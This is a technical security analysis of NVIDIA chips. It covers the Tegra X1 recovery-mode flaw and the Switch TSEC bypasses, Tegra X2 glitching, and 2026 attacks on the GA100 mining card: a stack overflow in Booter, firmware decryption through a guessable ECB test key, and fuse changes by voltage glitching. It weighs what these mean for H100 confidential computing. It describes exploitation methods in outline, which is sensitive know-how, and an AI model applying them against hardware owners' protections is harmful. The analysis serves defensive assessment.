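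Several common defences would have made this harder. According to Temkin, the ROM had no stack canaries (known values that reveal when something has overwritten the stack), no random placement of code and data, and no memory protection to stop the processor from running data as code.

The boot ROM normally locks away the secrets in the fuses and hides its own code before it hands over to the next program. The flaw was especially serious because the attacker's program ran before the boot ROM had done either. The attacker could therefore read the keys, start the main CPU at the highest privilege level, and replace the software that every later check depended on.

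The attack did not last beyond a restart, so the attacker had to repeat it over USB at each boot. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* points out that the attack did not touch the console's storage, so Nintendo's software could not detect it afterwards.

### Why NVIDIA could not repair chips it had sold

A boot ROM is part of the chip's circuitry, but NVIDIA left room for small corrections, called "ipatches". A manufacturer can store these in fuses, and the ROM applies them when it starts. But manufacturers burn another fuse at the end of production, which blocks access to the fuses that hold the patches. Temkin therefore proposed no solution for devices that customers already had.

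Temkin, quoted by Kotaku Australia, explains that blocking changes to the ROM makes devices safer. If owners could patch it after sale, someone with a powerful enough exploit could install their own patch and bypass boot security.

New devices were easier to protect. By July 2018, some newly sold consoles no longer had the flaw, probably because of factory patches, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). Nintendo was also preparing a revised model.

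Cisco (2018) did protect X1 products it had already sold, by releasing updates that permanently disabled recovery mode. It stays disabled even if the customer goes back to older software. The flaw is still in their ROM, but an attacker can no longer reach it. Cisco doesn't explain in its notice how the update works or whether Nintendo could have done the same. An ordinary software fix would not have been enough on the Switch, because the software is on a storage module, and the console enters recovery mode if someone removes that module. Cisco presumably changed a permanent setting in the chip, which its production process must have left changeable.

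### Which devices were affected

Temkin believed that the flaw affected all Tegra chips before the X2, which NVIDIA launched in 2016. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, refers only to "some" processors released before 2016. NVIDIA said in a notice, reproduced in G5 Cyber Security's *Security Notice*, that the X2 and later chips such as Xavier did not have this flaw.

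Nintendo had shipped about 15 million Switches by then, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*. NVIDIA's Shield and Google's Pixel C tablet used the same chip, as Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date* notes. Toradex's *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) lists computer modules with older Tegra chips as possibly affected. Toradex planned no action because the flaw matters only to customers who use secure boot.

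The flaw's severity scores are a poor guide for users of confidential computing. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-6242* (2018) gives it 6.8 out of 10, or "medium", on version 3 of the standard scale, which lowers scores when an attack requires physical access. In confidential computing, the possible attacker owns the building and already has that access, so a description of what a flaw allows is more useful to a customer than its score.

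### How the flaw became public

NVIDIA does not publish its boot ROMs, and the X1's ROM makes itself unreadable just before the next program starts. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) reports that several researchers independently used voltage glitching, which is fault injection through the power supply, to make the X1 skip the instruction that switches on the read protection. They could then copy the ROM.

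Once people could read the code, the flaw was easy to find. fail0verflow, a group known for work on games consoles, called it "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered it". TechCrunch reports that fail0verflow was the first to mention it publicly, in early January 2018. The group then gave Google 90 days' notice, due to end on 25 April, because many Android devices use Tegra chips.

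Temkin, a member of another group, ReSwitched, found the flaw independently and reported it to NVIDIA and to companies that use its chips, including Nintendo. Temkin agreed with NVIDIA to publish on 15 June, or earlier if another group published first. A third group, Team Xecuter, had already announced that it would sell a product based on this flaw or a similar one.

Someone leaked the flaw on 23 April, and Temkin and fail0verflow both released their work. Temkin told The Register (*I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, 2018) that once malicious groups can obtain an exploit for an unpatchable flaw, the public should know the details too. NVIDIA declined to comment to The Register but stressed in its notice that nobody could use the flaw over the internet.

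Both groups had given a few months' notice, but this could not help the owners of existing devices. It mainly helped companies that were still making devices or, like Cisco, had another way to close off recovery mode.

### The idea behind the repair

The X1 contains several Falcon cores. One of them, TSEC (Tegra Security Co-processor), mainly handles the keys for HDCP, the copy protection on HDMI connections. It has an encryption unit with 64 secret values, probably stored in fuses.

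hexkyz and SciresM (2021), in *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, describe the rules that the hardware applies to these secrets. Code in heavy secure mode can read some of them. It can use others as encryption keys without being able to read them. The most protected secrets are not even usable as keys until a program combines them with its own NVIDIA signature:

*program's key* = *encrypt*(*hidden secret*, *program's signature*)

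Each signed program therefore gets different keys from the same secret, and a modified program can't get the original's keys. The H100 similarly derives its attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements.

At first, TSEC's only role in starting the Switch was to produce one key unique to each console. This did little to stop an attacker who controlled the boot, since the attacker could run NVIDIA's signed program and copy the key it produced. With system update 6.2.0, NVIDIA and Nintendo gave TSEC much more to do:

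1. TSEC checks the settings of the chip's clock, memory and power controllers for signs that something other than Nintendo's software is in charge.
2. It halts the boot processor, which may be running an attacker's program.
3. It decrypts the console's bootloader with keys derived from its hidden secrets, and verifies the result.
4. It changes the address at which the boot processor will resume, so that the processor continues with the genuine bootloader.

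An attacker who used the ROM flaw would control almost everything on the chip, but not TSEC. The attacker would need TSEC to decrypt the bootloader, but running it to get a working console would mean losing control of that console. vbe0201, in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret*, calls the design "a mature attempt". The design used hardware already in every console, so Nintendo could deliver it in an ordinary update.

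The repair could protect only the new bootloader and the keys needed to run new versions of Nintendo's system, and only as long as TSEC's secrets did not leak. Owners of a vulnerable console could still run older software or their own programs.

### How researchers defeated TSEC

The researchers first attacked TSEC by redirecting its memory accesses, leaving its program unchanged. The ROM flaw let them do this by giving them control of the Tegra chip's memory management unit, which translates the addresses other components use. As a result, TSEC checked copies of the controllers' settings that the researchers had prepared, then put the decrypted bootloader and the keys in memory they could read.

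Nintendo closed this route a couple of months later with update 7.0.0. The update's new TSEC program bypassed address translation, which TSEC can do in heavy secure mode, and it also ran more checks.

Other attacks exploited mistakes in the signed programs. According to vbe0201, NVIDIA had kept one older program in the new design that read the size of a data block from a table it did not verify. An attacker could enter a false size and make the program overwrite its own stack. This was the same kind of mistake as in the boot ROM, and it let researchers run fragments of NVIDIA's signed code in an order they chose, with heavy secure privileges.

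NVIDIA could have written a corrected program, but TSEC had no way to revoke the old one. An attacker could always load the old program, which still had a valid signature and produced the same keys.

The next flaw was in the signature scheme. TSEC used AES to check programs, so the key for checking a signature could also create one. The chip derived this key from a hidden secret and a second value, which was normally zero but could be changed by the person loading the program. Once researchers controlled one signed program, they could use it to calculate the key for a particular second value. They could then sign their own code and load it with that value.

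To do this, they also needed to know how the chip condensed a program into the short code it signed. NVIDIA had not published the method, but SciresM worked it out in about an hour by testing combinations of simple operations against results from the chip.

A separate flaw let the researchers get the keys for update 7.0.0. TSEC checked an encrypted program's signature before decrypting it, and whoever loaded the program chose whether to decrypt it. The researchers could make the processor run a genuine program while it was still encrypted. With some programs, the encrypted bytes happened to contain a jump to code the researchers had prepared, which could then use the genuine program's keys. They discovered this less than 24 hours before Nintendo released the update.

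### Attacking code they could not read

hexkyz and SciresM expected further updates to block these attacks, so they looked for a flaw that no update could fix. The obvious target was the Falcon's own boot ROM, which checks every heavy secure program. The Falcon can execute this ROM, but there is no known way to read it.

They noticed that the ROM kept its temporary data in the Falcon's ordinary memory and did not clear all of it afterwards. The ROM also did not wait for earlier memory transfers to finish, so a transfer already under way could change the ROM's data during the check.

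To use this, they had to know what the ROM was doing at each moment. They studied the leftover data and used debugging registers that NVIDIA had not fully disabled. They tried thousands of possibilities until they had located the ROM's instructions and inferred what the important ones did. The work took them a combined 300 to 400 hours in February 2019.

The researchers could eventually make the ROM start their own code with any program's signature attached. The code could then derive that program's keys, which defeated the main purpose of the design. Nintendo's update 8.1.0 fixed the software flaws the researchers knew about in TSEC's newest program, but they used the ROM flaw to extract the new keys. They still had not seen the ROM's code when they published their account in November 2021.

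The table lists what TSEC did in each version of the system software and how the researchers got around it.

| System software | What TSEC did | How researchers got around it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6.2.0 | Produced a key for each console | Ran the signed program and copied the key |
| 6.2.0 | Checked the chip's settings; decrypted and verified the bootloader | Redirected TSEC's memory accesses |
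| 7.0.0 | Bypassed address translation and made more checks | Ran the genuine program in scrambled form |
| 8.1.0 | Ran a new program without the known software flaws | Used the flaw in the Falcon's boot ROM |

Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues (2019) also broke TSEC. In *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security*, they report running fragments of signed code in its high-security mode.

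hexkyz and SciresM state that the ROM flaw affects every Falcon with the same kind of encryption unit and that NVIDIA cannot fix it. They demonstrated it on two, TSEC and the Falcon that manages power for the X1's GPU, and recovered a different signing key from each. Both are in the same chip, so the claim about all other Falcons is an inference from their shared design. It is plausible for chips of that period. It is less certain for later ones such as Ampere, whose Falcon boot ROMs can check RSA signatures and so must contain at least some different code.

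### The Tegra X2

NVIDIA was right that the X2 did not have the flaw from 2018, but its boot ROM had other problems.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* showed in 2021 that an attacker could glitch the X2 with cheap equipment. The team found a hidden bootloader that NVIDIA uses for testing and disables with fuses before it ships the chip. A well-timed drop in voltage switched the bootloader back on, which let the researchers run their own code with the highest privileges and copy the boot ROM and the keys that decrypt later boot stages.

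Glitches often fail, but an attacker can automatically reset the chip and try again. If each attempt takes a fraction of a second, even a glitch that rarely works can succeed quickly. An attacker could also hide a small circuit in the device to repeat the glitch at every start.

NVIDIA reproduced the experiment and confirmed that glitching affected the X2 and earlier chips. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures.

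In December 2025, Katze disclosed another flaw at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany, in the talk *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*. The flaw is in the USB recovery mode of the X2's boot ROM. According to the talk's summary, it affects every X2 and no patch can fix it.

Katze had started in 2024 with a Magic Leap One, a headset that contains an X2. The manufacturer was shutting down the servers that owners needed to activate their headsets, and Katze objected to companies turning working devices into waste. Katze first used a flaw in bootloader source code that NVIDIA makes available. Magic Leap had modified this code, and Katze had to exploit the modified version without access to it. Katze then used fault injection to copy the boot ROM from an X2 development kit, and studied the copy to find the recovery-mode flaw.

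The flaw was hard to exploit because it gave access only to the USB controller's view of memory. Katze eventually ran code at the highest privilege level, and the same attack worked on Tesla's Autopilot computer.

| Chip | USB flaw published in 2018 | Voltage glitching | USB flaw presented in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1 | Affected | Affected | Unknown |
| Tegra X2 | Not affected | Affected | Affected |
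| Xavier and later | Not affected, according to NVIDIA | Countermeasures, according to NVIDIA | Unknown |

The X2 had been on the market for almost ten years when Katze gave the talk. A long period without a published flaw is therefore only weak evidence that a boot ROM is sound, particularly if few people have been able to read it. Finding the flaw also took someone with the right skills and a reason to look. Katze had relevant experience, having apparently given an earlier talk at Gulaschprogrammiernacht, *Breaking the black-box security coprocessor in the Nintendo Switch*.

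### What applies to a data-centre GPU

A games console has to resist its owner, who can open it, measure it and keep trying for years. Confidential computing likewise aims to resist the cloud company that owns the hardware. The Switch is therefore a closer comparison than an ordinary computer, whose owner usually wants its security to work.

Keeping the code secret delayed the researchers but did not stop them. They used glitches to copy two boot ROMs and defeated a third without reading it. Secrecy may have helped the 2018 flaw survive, since several people found it soon after they could read the code. An outside review before production could have found it too. SPARK is well suited to preventing this kind of mistake, but NVIDIA did not try it until later in 2018.

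The TSEC repair failed partly because a second security processor has its own boot ROM and signed programs, and depends on the rest of the chip. NVIDIA's current GPUs also divide security between several processors. An assessor shouldn't assume that the FSP, GSP and SEC2 are independent barriers, because they may share boot code, and a processor that starts later relies on the ones before it.

None of these attacks works directly on an H100, and some of the differences favour the GPU:

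- **The FSP has a different boot ROM.** It is a RISC-V core, and the new cores have memory protection, which the X1's ROM did not use.
- **NVIDIA can revoke firmware on its GPUs**, whereas an attacker could keep using TSEC's old signed programs.
- **Hopper uses public-key signatures**, so an attacker who extracts the checking key still cannot sign firmware.
- **NVIDIA has written parts of its newer boot ROMs in SPARK**, though it has not published which parts or what it proved about them.

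These changes address most known types of flaw, but a new ROM can contain new mistakes, as the X2's did. NVIDIA's countermeasures against glitching are also hard to judge without test results.

Some attacks require plugging a cable into the server or soldering a circuit to the GPU, which the cloud operator's staff can do but other customers cannot. Physical access is not always necessary. hexkyz first reached TSEC through flaws in the Switch's ordinary software and could then load programs onto it. On GPUs that still boot through Falcon cores, the host's driver loads signed programs during normal operation.

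Many people wanted to run their own software on a Switch, and they could experiment on a device they owned. Far fewer people can risk damaging a data-centre GPU, so fewer have probably tried to break its security. Those who do try may want to steal a valuable AI model or medical records, and they have no reason to publish what they find. More hobbyists may examine these GPUs once old ones are cheap.

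A console owner only has to get a program running, but a cloud operator also has to convince a remote customer that the GPU is still genuine. A boot ROM flaw could make this possible if it let the operator read the GPU's identity key before the chip blocks access to it. The operator could then forge attestation reports, even for firmware that NVIDIA never signed.

If NVIDIA learned that someone had stolen one GPU's key, it could revoke that GPU's certificate. But if every GPU of a model had the same ROM flaw, revoking all their certificates would shut out honest operators along with dishonest ones. NVIDIA would have to leave the certificates valid, revoke them all, or find a way to make the flaw unreachable, as Cisco did.

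Before buying, a large customer can ask NVIDIA whether the FSP's boot ROM has a recovery mode, over which connections that mode accepts data, and whether NVIDIA or the operator can turn it off permanently. The customer can also ask whether NVIDIA can correct the ROM with fuses after the GPU has left the factory and, if so, what stops an attacker from doing the same. Another question is whether the ROM locks the identity key before it reads anything from outside the chip.

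## The 2026 attacks on the A100's chip

In 2021, NVIDIA launched the CMP 170HX, a card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It has the same GA100 chip as the A100, but NVIDIA disabled much of the chip's computing power and most of its memory. After Ethereum stopped relying on miners, the card's price fell from about $5,000 new to $400–500 second-hand, according to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026). People could now experiment cheaply on an A100 chip, and a card without the limits would be worth far more.

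In 2026, three researchers published ways to remove the limits. In the paper *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, published in June, Jon Pry of Arizona State University described a flaw in a program that NVIDIA had signed. In September, Krohn explained in a conference talk in Darmstadt, *FACEB13D exploit*, how a team had read NVIDIA's encrypted firmware and attacked a signed program. In November, Kate's *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* reported permanently changing the chip's fuses by disturbing its power supply.

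All three worked on Ampere hardware, which lacks the H100's confidential mode. Their results test protections that NVIDIA says it had introduced by the Ampere generation, but they do not break H100 confidential computing.

| Work | Access needed | What it unlocked | What stayed locked or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pry | Control of the host's software | Heavy secure mode; limits on computing, memory and the PCIe bus | PCIe speeds from the third generation up; some memory settings |
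| Krohn | Control of the host's software | 64 GB of memory; 200 trillion calculations per second (TFLOPS) | The last 16 GB, which Kate later found working on most cards |
| Kate | The card itself, with changes to its circuit board | 64 to 80 GB of memory; 120 to 126 processing units; NVLink | Image and video decoders and the division of one GPU into several, all untested |

The details of Pry's work here come from King of Computer Media's account. The speed figures in that account are unreliable because it reports a 31-fold gain, but the speeds it gives, 0.39 and 94 TFLOPS, differ by a factor of about 240.

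### An unchecked copy in a signed program

On Ampere, SEC2 runs a program called Booter in heavy secure mode, and Booter checks and starts the GPU's main firmware. To do this, it has to fetch data that the host has prepared.

According to King of Computer Media, the flawed program took the length of one block of data from the host without checking that the block would fit in the space reserved for it. A host could therefore make the program copy data past the end of that space and overwrite a return address. NVIDIA had made much the same mistake in the Tegra X1's boot ROM and in a program for TSEC, that chip's security processor.

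Unlike the X1's boot ROM, this program had a stack canary to catch such an overflow. At the start of a function, the program puts a copy *c* of a reference value *g* between the function's data and its return address. Before the function returns, the program compares the two and stops if they differ:

*continue only if c = g*

An overflow that reaches the return address normally changes *c* on the way, and the comparison fails. This check works only if the attacker cannot also change *g*. NVIDIA's development tools had placed *g* in the same writable memory, where the overflow could reach it. If the attacker overwrites both with the same value, they match and the program continues.

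Falcon's simple design made this possible, because its data memory has no read-only areas to hold the canary's reference value and no forbidden gaps to stop a long copy. The tools put the value in this memory by default, so other Falcon programs built with them may have equally weak canaries, though this matters only if a program also has an overflow.

The paper also suggests why NVIDIA could have missed the mistake. Tools that search code for flaws usually look for processor instructions that write to memory, or for calls to standard copying functions. Here, Falcon's copy unit moved the data. The code that starts such a transfer only writes a few numbers to control registers, which a tool may not recognise as a copy. Pry's paper therefore recommends that customers ask vendors for a security analysis that covers these transfers.

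Heavy secure mode blocks outsiders from reading a Falcon's memory, so the attacker cannot watch the overflow. But programs in this mode run without interruptions, parallel tasks or changing memory allocations, and behave the same way every time. The researchers simulated the program cycle by cycle on another computer, which let them predict what the hidden memory contained.

Once they controlled the program, they let the host write to registers that override the fuse settings. According to King of Computer Media, the changes survived a functional reset and a driver reinstallation because the registers are in a part of the chip that stays powered. Cutting the power completely should undo the changes, since the fuses themselves are unaltered, although according to the same account the procedure is needed only once.

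This persistence matters in a data centre, where operators often reset a GPU between customers. The previous user or the host might have changed settings that the reset does not clear. NVIDIA says that resetting an H100 erases memory and session keys. A customer should ask whether the reset also restores every register that can weaken a protection.

### Why a valid signature did not help

The boot ROM checked the program's signature and correctly accepted it, because NVIDIA had released that exact file with the flaw in it. The signature did not cover the data that the host supplied afterwards.

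The attacker also didn't need to change the signed code, only to run fragments of it in a new order, as in the attack on TSEC. The code would therefore still match its signature if the chip checked it again during the attack.

For the same reason, attestation would help little against a similar flaw in a newer GPU. The hashes in the attestation report describe the firmware as the GPU loaded it, so they would still match.

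Revoking the flawed program would help only on cards that receive the change, and an owner who wants to unlock a mining card has good reason to refuse it. A dishonest cloud operator does too, but its customers can at least demand recent firmware before they send any data.

### How researchers read the encrypted firmware

To plan this kind of attack, researchers need to know which code fragments a program contains. NVIDIA encrypts Falcon programs, so Krohn's team looked for a way to read them.

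According to Krohn, NVIDIA ships two versions of every program for the GA100, one for production chips and one for testing, each with its own encryption and signing keys. The team compared firmware for the A100 and the mining card and discovered that NVIDIA had encrypted Falcon code in the card's flash memory with AES in ECB, a weak mode.

AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. ECB encrypts each block separately, whereas a stronger mode, CBC, first combines it with the previous encrypted block. If *P*ᵢ is a block of the program, *C*ᵢ is its encrypted form and *E* is encryption with the secret key, then:

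- ECB: *C*ᵢ = *E*(*P*ᵢ)
- CBC: *C*ᵢ = *E*(*P*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁)

With ECB, identical blocks of the program are still identical after encryption. NVIDIA had filled the unused space at the end of each piece of code with zeros, which showed up as a repeating pattern in the test version, so the team knew both the original and the encrypted form of one block.

That pair doesn't reveal the key, but it allows a quick test of any guess by encrypting a block of zeros with the guessed key and checking whether the pattern appears. Even AES's shortest keys have 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so a computer that tried a trillion per second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. The team succeeded because NVIDIA had not chosen the test key at random.

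The predictable key was therefore a worse mistake than the encryption mode. CBC would have hidden the repeated blocks, but someone who guessed where the zeros were could still have tested keys. ECB with a random key would have exposed the repeated blocks without making the program readable.

Nobody can sign firmware with the test key, because NVIDIA signs with separate RSA keys. A production card should also reject programs signed for testing. But the team only needed to read the test version, which showed them how the production version worked. In the decrypted Booter, they found an overflow, probably the one in Pry's paper, and worked out which fragments of signed code to use.

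NVIDIA encrypted the production copy, but the same package included a nearly identical copy encrypted with a weaker key. A reviewer of the H100 can check whether its firmware packages also include test versions. If they do, NVIDIA should be able to confirm that it chose those keys at random. Even if the keys are random, the signed code must be secure against people who can read it.

Krohn's team also used an engineering sample of the A100 to find out where the mining card's limits came from. They tried different versions of the mining card's firmware on the sample and concluded that the firmware imposed the limits, not fuses or defects. The experiment shows that firmware can restrict an otherwise capable chip, but their conclusion was only partly right, because Kate later unlocked more by changing fuses. Both findings would fit King of Computer Media's account, in which firmware reads the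 fuses and then enforces many of the limits, so an attacker can intervene at either point.

### Changing fuses with a voltage fault

Chip makers rarely get every part of a large chip to work. NVIDIA uses fuses to switch off defective parts, and also switches off working parts to make cheaper products. Kate counts almost 20 products based on the GA100. As manufactured, the chip has 128 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do most of its calculations. NVIDIA enables 108 of them on an A100, so it can still sell chips with some defects as A100s.

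Antipov (2026) reports in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, a Russian news article on Kate's work, that the chip has 16,384 fuses. Ordinary commands cannot change some of the fuses' settings after manufacturing. Kate attached a small home-made circuit that briefly disturbed the chip's supply voltage while the card started. When this worked, the fuse controller misread the settings that protect the fuses, and Kate could program new values.

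The new fuse values are permanent even though the disturbance lasts only a moment, so someone with brief access to a card could alter it, remove the extra equipment and return the card to service. On the Tegra X2, by contrast, an attacker using voltage glitching had to repeat the fault at every start to keep control.

Antipov reports that the attack required Kate to alter the card's power connections and restart the card many times, and that finding working settings takes one to 48 hours per chip. Leong (2026) reports in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* that the parts cost about $8 to $10 and that a mistake can destroy the card. That risk may deter a hobbyist, but a cloud operator with thousands of GPUs can afford to lose a few.

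Kate also identifies a mistake in how NVIDIA uses the fuses. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back. If 1 always meant "more restricted", an attacker who could program fuses could only tighten the restrictions, which might ruin the card but would not unlock it. On the GA100, however, programming more fuses can sometimes relax a restriction. NVIDIA may have wanted this flexibility to turn one chip into many products, but it left write protection as the only barrier.

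A customer could ask NVIDIA whether anyone can gain access by programming more security fuses, and whether a brief misreading of the fuses at start-up can make a restricted chip behave as an unrestricted one. A one-way design solves the first problem but not the second, because the chip can misread a 1 as a 0 without any change to the fuse.

### What the voltage attack unlocked

The mining card is sold in 8 GB and 10 GB versions. Kate found that the 8 GB version contains about 80 GB of memory and the 10 GB version about 40 GB. King of Computer Media, however, reports that Pry expanded a 10 GB card to 80 GB and checked every address by writing data and reading it back. It also describes differences between production batches, which might explain why the two accounts differ.

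On the 8 GB version, an earlier software method reached 64 GB, and the voltage attack reached between 64 and 80 GB. Leong and Antipov both report that nine of the ten cards Kate examined had 80 GB of working memory and one had 64 GB. Antipov adds that Kate tested the memory with artificial workloads and two programs for running language models.

Kate's unlocked cards have about 120 to 126 working processing units, more than an A100. In a test of ordinary half-precision arithmetic, one reached 85.858 TFLOPS, against 72.488 for a retail A100:

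85.858 / 72.488 ≈ 1.18

That card had 124 units, about 15% more than the A100's 108, which accounts for most of the 18% gain. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the claim of beating an A100 rests on this one benchmark. The result also cannot be compared directly with Krohn's 200 TFLOPS, which probably refers to the chip's specialised matrix units.

Kate got two cards to communicate over NVLink. According to Antipov, this took further changes to the circuit board and a way around a firmware check. Antipov also reports that Kate restored fourth-generation PCIe speed, which Pry could not do. Kate's published benchmark doesn't demonstrate this, since it shows the bus running only at third-generation speed.

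NVIDIA's driver still lists the unlocked cards as "NVIDIA Graphics Device", not as A100s. Making a card work like a better product does not automatically give it that product's identity. This difference would matter more on an H100, where a remote customer checks the GPU's certificate.

### The claim of fault countermeasures

NVIDIA's post on H100 confidential computing lists countermeasures against fault injection among the features the company added in the Turing and Ampere generations. Kate's experiment shows that whatever protection the GA100 had did not stop a fault in the fuse controller. Kate tested mining cards, but an A100 has the same chip and is probably vulnerable too.

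The post gives too little detail to choose among several possible explanations. NVIDIA may have protected the processors that check signatures but not the fuse controller. The GA100 may lack countermeasures that other Ampere chips have, since the post treats two generations together. Or NVIDIA may have protected the controller and the protection failed. Each explanation would have different implications for Hopper.

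A buyer should therefore give little weight to the word "countermeasures" unless NVIDIA names the components they cover and provides test results. Kate says another researcher found the same vulnerability independently, so finding it did not take exceptional luck.

The result also bears on whether fault injection is a "basic" physical attack, which NVIDIA doesn't specify in its white paper. NVIDIA's H100 post is broader, listing "physical attacks" among the threats it covers. An attack that uses about $10 of parts and doesn't require opening the chip's package seems basic in the ordinary sense. If a similar attack worked on an H100, NVIDIA could hardly argue that it was too exotic for its promise to cover.

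Kate told NVIDIA's product security team about the findings before publishing them. Antipov's report mentions this warning but gives no response from NVIDIA.

### Would the booter flaw work on Hopper or Blackwell?

According to King of Computer Media, Pry's paper argues that the flaw matters well beyond mining cards. GPU confidential computing depends on privileged firmware, so a host that used a flaw in a signed program to take over such firmware could bypass the protection on a customer's data. The account names the H100 and Blackwell, but the argument is based on their design, not on a demonstrated attack on either.

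The flaw in Booter is unlikely to affect data-centre GPUs that start through the FSP, because they run the FMC in place of Booter.

The A100's preview of confidential computing is a more immediate concern. There, SEC2 held the session key and signed the attestation reports. Booter also runs on SEC2 with the highest Falcon privileges, so a host that controlled Booter might have been able to reach those secrets. This is an inference, because the preview used special firmware and Pry's attack was on a mining card. Anyone who still relies on the preview may want to ask NVIDIA about it.

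The FMC could still have the same kind of flaw, since it also relies on sizes the driver supplies, and its code is as closed as Booter's.

NVIDIA's RISC-V cores should make the mistake harder to exploit. They have memory protection, which Falcon lacked, so the firmware could keep a canary's reference value in an area that ordinary code cannot change. But this protection applies to the core's own instructions, whereas in Pry's attack the copy unit wrote to memory. NVIDIA's IOPMP hardware does restrict copy units, but how much it helps depends on its settings. If the firmware lets the copy unit write to one large area that holds both the incoming data and the stack, an overflow inside that area is still possible.

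SPARK's proofs could prevent the mistake altogether, but only if the programmer describes the hardware copy correctly. A function that starts a transfer could have the precondition

*length* ≤ *size of the destination*

and the proof tool would then require every caller to satisfy it. Without such a contract, the tool might see only a few harmless writes to control registers, much as the search tools do. A large customer could ask whether the FMC is in SPARK and whether its contracts cover hardware copies.

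It would also help to know whether Hopper and Blackwell still accept any signed Falcon programs, which some of NVIDIA's newer microcontrollers can run. As vbe0201 notes, NVIDIA has used Falcon in GPUs, the Nintendo Switch and the Shield, so a lot of Falcon code exists. If an H100 still runs some of it with high privileges, the host may have more programs to attack than the FSP's boot sequence suggests.

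### Would the voltage attack work on them?

The move from Falcon to RISC-V is less reassuring against this attack, because Kate attacked the fuse controller, not a Falcon core. A new security processor still needs to read its settings from fuses. If NVIDIA kept the same controller in Hopper, the FSP could run flawless code and still start with the wrong settings.

No public description allows a comparison of the controllers in the two generations, but the memory repairs on some Hopper GPUs show that NVIDIA can still program fuses after manufacture. The company must prevent attackers from doing the same, even when they can disturb the power supply.

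Attestation gives Hopper a defence that the mining card did not need, because a mining card's owner does not have to prove to anyone else that the card is unaltered. Hopper's measurements cover fuses, so if an operator altered a measured fuse, the customer would probably see a mismatch and could refuse to use the GPU.

This defence works only if the measurements are still trustworthy. An operator who used a fault to switch on a debugging feature might be able to read the GPU's identity key and forge a report with the expected fuse values. On an H100, stealing that key would be much more serious than gaining extra memory. Kate's listed results concern memory, processing units and connections to other devices, and don't include the theft of an identity key.

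For confidential computing, an assessor should worry more about the voltage attack than about the flaw in Booter. NVIDIA replaced the vulnerable program, but it has not shown publicly that it replaced the vulnerable fuse hardware. The evidence is still indirect, because a fault that works on one chip may not be useful on another with similar circuits.

As with the Tegra X2, the flaws took years to surface. Pry appeared about five years after NVIDIA launched the CMP 170HX, once used cards had become cheap. The H100 is newer and much more expensive.

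### Other modifications in 2026

Consumer cards provide further clues. In October, developers removed a limit that made GeForce RTX 20, 30 and 40 cards run a common type of AI calculation at half speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* calls this a "firmware exploit". According to TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026), the developers' software changes speed settings in the GPU before NVIDIA's driver loads.

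On an RTX 3090 Ti, the speed of one type of matrix calculation rose from 87.5 to 157.4 TFLOPS. The reports do not connect this to the flaw in Booter or to Kate's fault, and none of the cards is from the Hopper or Blackwell generation. The result mainly shows that NVIDIA left an important product limit where host software could change it, though the company may protect customers' data more carefully than a speed limit.

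Another modification works on Blackwell, but only on its consumer cards. TechSpot's *This mod lets Nvidia GeForce owners run a custom VBIOS* (2026) describes software that makes the GSP's firmware start with an altered VBIOS on GeForce RTX 30, 40 and 50 cards, without changing the copy in the card's flash memory. Owners can then change power and voltage limits. The developer raised the power limit of what appears to be an RTX 5090 from 600 to 700 watts.

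TechSpot says the method gets around NVIDIA's signature lock without breaking it. It uses an existing way to supply a replacement VBIOS through the driver, which the developer expects NVIDIA to close in a later driver. The method does not give the owner control of the GSP, and the article reports no test of confidential computing.

A laboratory with a data-centre Blackwell GPU could turn on confidential mode, offer the GPU an altered VBIOS in the same way, and see whether the firmware accepts it. If it does, the laboratory could then check whether the attestation report lists the original VBIOS in flash memory or the altered one that the firmware used. A report that still listed the original would hide the change from the customer.

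## Updating firmware and responding to a disclosed flaw

NVIDIA announces product flaws in security bulletins, usually together with a version that fixes them. A customer who rents a GPU can install some fixes but has to wait for the cloud operator to install others. In the meantime, the customer can refuse any GPU that still runs the old firmware.

### Who installs which firmware

The customer updates the FMC and GSP-RM by installing a newer driver, after which the GPU needs a reset. The operator has to update the VBIOS and the FSP's firmware on the card, for example through the baseboard management controller. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA blocks permanent administrative access to the GPU over "in-band" connections, which include the customer's virtual machine. This should keep one customer from leaving altered firmware for the next, but it also means a customer can't install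 an urgent fix on the card.

| Firmware | Where it comes from | Who updates it in a cloud | How the customer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMC and GSP-RM | Driver package | Customer | Driver version and manifest |
| VBIOS | Flash memory on the card | Operator | VBIOS version and manifest |
| FSP firmware | Flash memory on the card | Operator | Probably through the VBIOS manifest |
| Boot ROMs | The chip itself | Nobody | Ask NVIDIA which GPUs a flaw affects |

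NVIDIA releases the card firmware for servers with eight GPUs in bundles with their own version numbers. Several customers may be using the GPUs in one server, so an operator has a reason to postpone an update that interrupts them all. A large customer can set a deadline for security updates in its contract. A customer who rents only a container probably depends on the provider for the driver as well.

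### What prevents a return to an old version

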